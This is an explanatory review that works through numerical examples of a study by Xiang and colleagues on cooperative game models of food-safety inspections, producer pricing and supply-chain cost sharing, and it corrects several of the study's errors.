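Nearly ten Chinese government departments once shared responsibility for food safety. In 2018 the government combined several of them into the State Administration for Market Regulation, but the agriculture, health, public security and other departments kept part of the work. Departments sign agreements to work together, but Xiang and colleagues point out that an agreement can end as soon as one side refuses to cooperate, and that some departments always give more than they gain.

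In their model, three departments each decide whether to join an inspection. If at least one joins, the inspection takes place and a higher authority pays a reward R. The authority judges only the overall result, so each department gets R/3, even if it stayed out. The work costs C if the participants don't cooperate, and they split this cost equally. Cooperation lowers the total cost to rC for two departments and to qC for three, with q < r < 1. Xiang and colleagues assume that R is more than C but less than 2C.

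Let R = 12, C = 9, r = 0.8 and q = 0.6. The inspection then costs 9 without cooperation, 7.20 if two departments cooperate and 5.40 if all three do. Without cooperation, the payoffs are:

| Departments that join | Each participant | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 − 9 = −5 | 4 | 3 |
| Two | 4 − 4.50 = −0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| Three | 4 − 3 = 1 | – | 3 |

A department always does better by staying out. It saves 5 if no other department joins, 4.50 if one does and 3 if both do, so in the only equilibrium no department inspects anything.

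The total is 3 regardless of how many departments take part. (Xiang and colleagues give the total for full participation as (R − C)/3, but it should be R − C.) The coordination gain from holding the inspection is therefore 3, and a second or third participant adds value only through synergy.

The model describes a free-rider problem, in which any department could carry out the inspection alone but each hopes another will do it. Xiang and colleagues call the outcome a tragedy of the anticommons, a term the legal scholar Michael Heller coined in 1998 for resources that go unused because many owners can each block their use. That term doesn't fit here, because no department in the model can block an inspection.

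### The synergy and its division

Cooperation here only lowers costs, so δ is the amount a group saves:

| Departments that join | Group that cooperates | Cost without cooperation | Cost with cooperation | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Both participants, with or without the third department | 9 | 7.20 | 1.80 |
| Three | Any two | 6 | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| Three | All three | 9 | 5.40 | 3.60 |

If all three join but only two cooperate, those two do two-thirds of the work and save a fifth of its cost. δ is zero in all other cases. The grand coalition is worth 3 if one department joins, 4.80 if two join and 6.60 if all three join.

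Under the Shapley value, each department gets 1 + 1.20 = 2.20 if all three join. If two join, each of them gets −0.50 + 0.90 = 0.40, and the third keeps its 4. Equal division pools the reward and the costs and gives each department a third of the grand coalition's value. The next table compares what a department gets under the two rules, depending on how many others join.

| Others that join | Shapley value: joins | Shapley value: stays out | Equal division: joins | Equal division: stays out |
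|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Two | 2.20 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.60 |

Under the Shapley value, staying out is still better in every row, so nobody joins. Equal division makes joining better in every row, so everybody joins.

The synergy at full participation, 3.60, is larger than the 3 the departments would earn in total without it. Under the Shapley value, however, each department still does better by staying out when the other two join. It gets (R − qC)/3 if all three join and R/3 if it alone stays out, so joining lowers its payoff by qC/3, which is 1.80 here and positive for every q above zero. Even if cooperation made the inspection free, a department would get 4 either way. Greater savings therefore cannot give a department a reason to join as long as those who stay out also receive the reward.

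The division at full participation is still in the core at that profile because the synergy there is convex. But a department decides whether to join before the players reach that profile.

With these numbers, the Shapley value is not marginalist in this game, although Xiang and colleagues say it is. A marginalist value would rank the profiles for each department in the same order as the original payoffs. A department's original payoff is lower if it joins with one other (−0.50) than if nobody joins (0), but its Shapley payment is higher (0.40 against 0). Xiang and colleagues are still right that nobody joins, because joining lowers a department's payment whatever the others do.

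Their result for equal division is also correct, but the payoffs they print are too high. At full participation they give each department R − qC, or 6.60, which is the total for all three. Each department should get a third of that, 2.20. They also repeat the mistake from their general proposition by describing full participation as an equilibrium of the original game.

Equal division requires large side payments. If only two departments join, the third has to pay them 2.40 of its 4, or 1.20 each. If only one joins, the other two each pay it 3. So, as in the grazing game, the rule has to bind the departments before they decide.

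With synergy, the second and third participants each raise the total by 1.80 and, under this rule, their own payment by 0.60. Without it, the total would be 3 for any number of participants, so once one department had joined, the others would get 1 each whether they joined or not.

### Bonuses and rewards for taking part

The higher authority could also leave the Shapley division in place and pay each participant a bonus, which is an outside subsidy. The bonus adds to a participant's own payoff, so the Shapley value leaves it with that department. The amount must cover what the department loses by joining:

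| Others that join | Loss from joining |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| One | 3.60 |
| Two | 1.80 |

A bonus of 1.80 each, or 5.40 in total, is enough to keep all three departments in once they have joined. But nobody joining is also an equilibrium at this bonus, because a department that joined alone would still lose 3.20. Joining is the better choice whatever the others do only if the bonus is more than 5 each, which costs more than 15 in total if all three join.

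A bonus that depends on the number of participants is cheaper. The authority could promise slightly more than 5 to a department that joins alone, slightly more than 3.60 each to two participants and slightly more than 1.80 each to three. Each department then does better by joining whatever the others do, so all three join and the authority pays slightly more than 5.40 in total. As in the schemes that Monderer and Tennenholtz study, it never has to pay the larger sums promised for one or two participants if the departments believe its promises. The 5.40 still exceeds the whole synergy of 3.60.

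Xiang and colleagues recommend giving joint inspections more weight when departments are assessed, which would raise R. Under the Shapley value, raising R would not bring in all three departments. R affects a department's decision to join only if neither of the others joins, since otherwise it gets a third of the reward whether or not it joins. If R were above 27, one department would inspect alone and the other two would still stay out.

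They also recommend assessing how much each department takes part. Suppose the authority splits the same reward of 12 equally among only the departments that join. Under the Shapley value, a department now gets 3 if it joins alone, 2.40 if it joins with one other and 2.20 if all three join. It gets 0 if it stays out, so all three join, and the authority needs no extra money. They would join even without synergy, when the payoffs would be 3, 1.50 and 1. But the authority has to be able to see who took part, and in the original case it judged only the overall result.

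Pooling the costs also requires that the departments can verify one another's expenses. Unrecorded effort would bring back the free-riding problem of Holmstrom's partnerships.

### Two producers who agree on a price

The second case concerns two producers of the same food product, each with a cost of c per unit. Each firm i chooses a price and a level of green investment g_i, which costs μg_i² and cannot exceed a limit A. Buyers choose the cheaper product. If both firms charge the same price p, each sells half of

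Q = a − bp + λ(g_1 + g_2),

where λ measures how strongly green investment attracts buyers.

If the firms compete on price, they undercut each other until the price equals c. Neither firm can then recover the cost of an investment, so neither invests and both earn nothing. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors seem enough to eliminate all profit. Xiang and colleagues list the usual reasons this rarely happens, such as limited capacity and differences between products, and add that firms often cooperate.

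In their cooperative version, the firms choose their investments separately and then set the price together. This fits the two-stage structure of Brandenburger and Stuart. For any pair of investments, the price that maximises the firms' total profit is

p = [a + bc + λ(g_1 + g_2)] / (2b).

Xiang and colleagues set the pair's value equal to the sum of the two firms' profits, so the cooperation benefit δ is zero at every profile. The firms gain only by coordinating to avoid a price war. The agreed price acts as their collaboration set.

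Since δ is zero, the Shapley value gives each firm its own profit. Each firm then invests

g = λ(a − bc) / [2(4μb − λ²)].

Under equal division of the total profit, each invests

g = λ(a − bc) / (4μb − 2λ²),

which is more than twice as much. Both formulas are correct if μ is above λ²/(2b) and the result does not exceed A. Xiang and colleagues apply the second formula whenever μ is above this threshold. But just above it, the formula gives investments larger than A, and the firms then invest A.

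For example, let a = 12, b = 1, c = 4, λ = 1 and μ = 1.5. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would pay minus what they do pay, and with this demand it equals Q²/2.

| | Price war | Joint price, own profits | Joint price, equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per firm | 0 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Price | 4 | 8.80 | 10 |
| Units sold | 8 | 4.80 | 6 |
| Profit per firm | 0 | 10.56 | 12 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 11.52 | 18 |

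Dividing profits equally increases investment because each firm's investment attracts buyers for both. If each firm keeps its own profit, it gets half of the extra revenue from its investment but pays the whole cost. Under equal division it still gets half of the extra revenue but pays only half of the cost, so it chooses the investment that is best for the pair.

Equal division also makes the price agreement easier to keep. If each firm keeps its own profit, a firm that cuts its price from 8.80 to 8.40 takes the whole market and earns 18.40 instead of 10.56. If the firms pool their profits, undercutting lowers the total from 24 to at most 19, so the firm that undercuts also earns less.

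Xiang and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage cooperation between producers. But the firms cooperate by fixing a price, which competition law generally forbids, and the price rises from 4 to 10. Under equal division, the sum of profits and consumer surplus rises from 32 to 42, but buyers lose 14. The gain in this sum also depends on how much buyers value the greener product. If λ were zero, the firms would not invest, the joint price would be 8 and the sum would fall to 24.

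### A supply chain that shares the cost

The last case does include a cooperation benefit. A supplier buys raw material at c per unit and sells it to a manufacturer, the manufacturer sells the finished food to a distributor, and the distributor sells it at a price p. Demand is

Q = a − bp + g,

where g is the manufacturer's green investment, which costs μg². The three firms get shares β_S, β_M and β_D of the margin p − c, and these shares add up to 1. If the firms do not cooperate, logistics cost the manufacturer a fraction l_1 of the margin on each unit and the distributor a fraction l_2. Their payoffs are

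f_S = β_S(p − c)Q,

f_M = (β_M − l_1)(p − c)Q − μg²,

f_D = (β_D − l_2)(p − c)Q.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the logistics costs disappear if all three cooperate, so

δ(N,x) = (l_1 + l_2)(p − c)Q.

They set δ to zero for two firms, which is a strong assumption because the manufacturer and distributor may well be able to coordinate deliveries without the supplier.

A manufacturer acting alone chooses the investment that maximises its own payoff, and the three firms together choose the one that maximises their total:

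separately: g = (β_M − l_1)(p − c) / (2μ),

together: g = (p − c) / (2μ).

The manufacturer invests too little on its own because it pays the whole cost but gets only part of the margin. Suppose a = 12, b = 1, c = 4 and μ = 1.5 as before, and the price is 10. The manufacturer gets half of the margin, the supplier and distributor get a quarter each, and l_1 and l_2 are both 0.1.

| | Separately | Together |
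|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.80 | 2 |
| Units sold | 2.80 | 4 |
| Payoff sum | 12.48 | 13.20 |
| Cooperation benefit | 0 | 4.80 |
| Total | 12.48 | 18 |

The total rises by 5.52, of which 0.72 is a coordination gain and 4.80 is synergy. The two are linked because the logistics saving grows with the number of units sold, which makes a larger investment worthwhile. Without the saving, the best joint investment would be 1.60.

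Xiang and colleagues divide the total by having each firm pay the same share of the investment cost as it gets of the margin. The supplier and the distributor each contribute 1.50 towards the manufacturer's cost of 6, and each firm ends up with its share β of the total. This division differs from the Shapley value, although Xiang and colleagues equate the two. The Shapley value gives each firm its own payoff, after the manufacturer has paid for the investment, plus a third of the 4.80.

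| | Supplier | Manufacturer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | 4.20 | 5.76 | 2.52 |
| Shapley value, with an investment of 2 | 7.60 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Proportional cost sharing | 4.50 | 9 | 4.50 |

Under the Shapley value, the manufacturer would get less than it earns by acting separately, and would invest only 0.93 if it chose its own investment. Under proportional cost sharing, it gets half of the total, so it chooses to invest 2. With fixed shares, this rule is egalitarian in Xiang and colleagues' sense.

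All three firms therefore prefer the price that maximises the total:

p = [2μ(a + bc) − c] / (4μb − 1), if 4μb > 1.

In the example this price is 8.80, with an investment of 1.60 and a total of 19.20. Xiang and colleagues claim that the price forms an equilibrium with any shares β_S and β_M that sum to at most 1, but they also list these shares among the firms' strategies. The total does not depend on the shares, so a supplier that could raise its share from 0.25 to 0.35 would increase its payment from 4.80 to 6.72. The claim therefore holds only if the firms have fixed the shares in advance, as Xiang and colleagues assume earlier.

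They also misread their own formula when they say that cheaper green technology lowers the price. The derivative they calculate is negative, so the price rises when μ falls. If μ falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the price rises from 8.80 to 9, because the firms invest more and buyers will pay more for a greener product. The firms' total profit rises from 19.20 to 20.

Buyers can still gain, since they purchase 5 units instead of 4.80 and consumer surplus rises from 11.52 to 12.50. If the government lowers μ by paying part of the investment cost, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, the subsidy costs 0.25 · 2² = 1. Firms and buyers together gain 1.78, so the subsidy is worth its cost in this example. But it raises investment only from 1.60 to 2, while at a price of 10 cost sharing raised it from 0.80 to 2 without public money.
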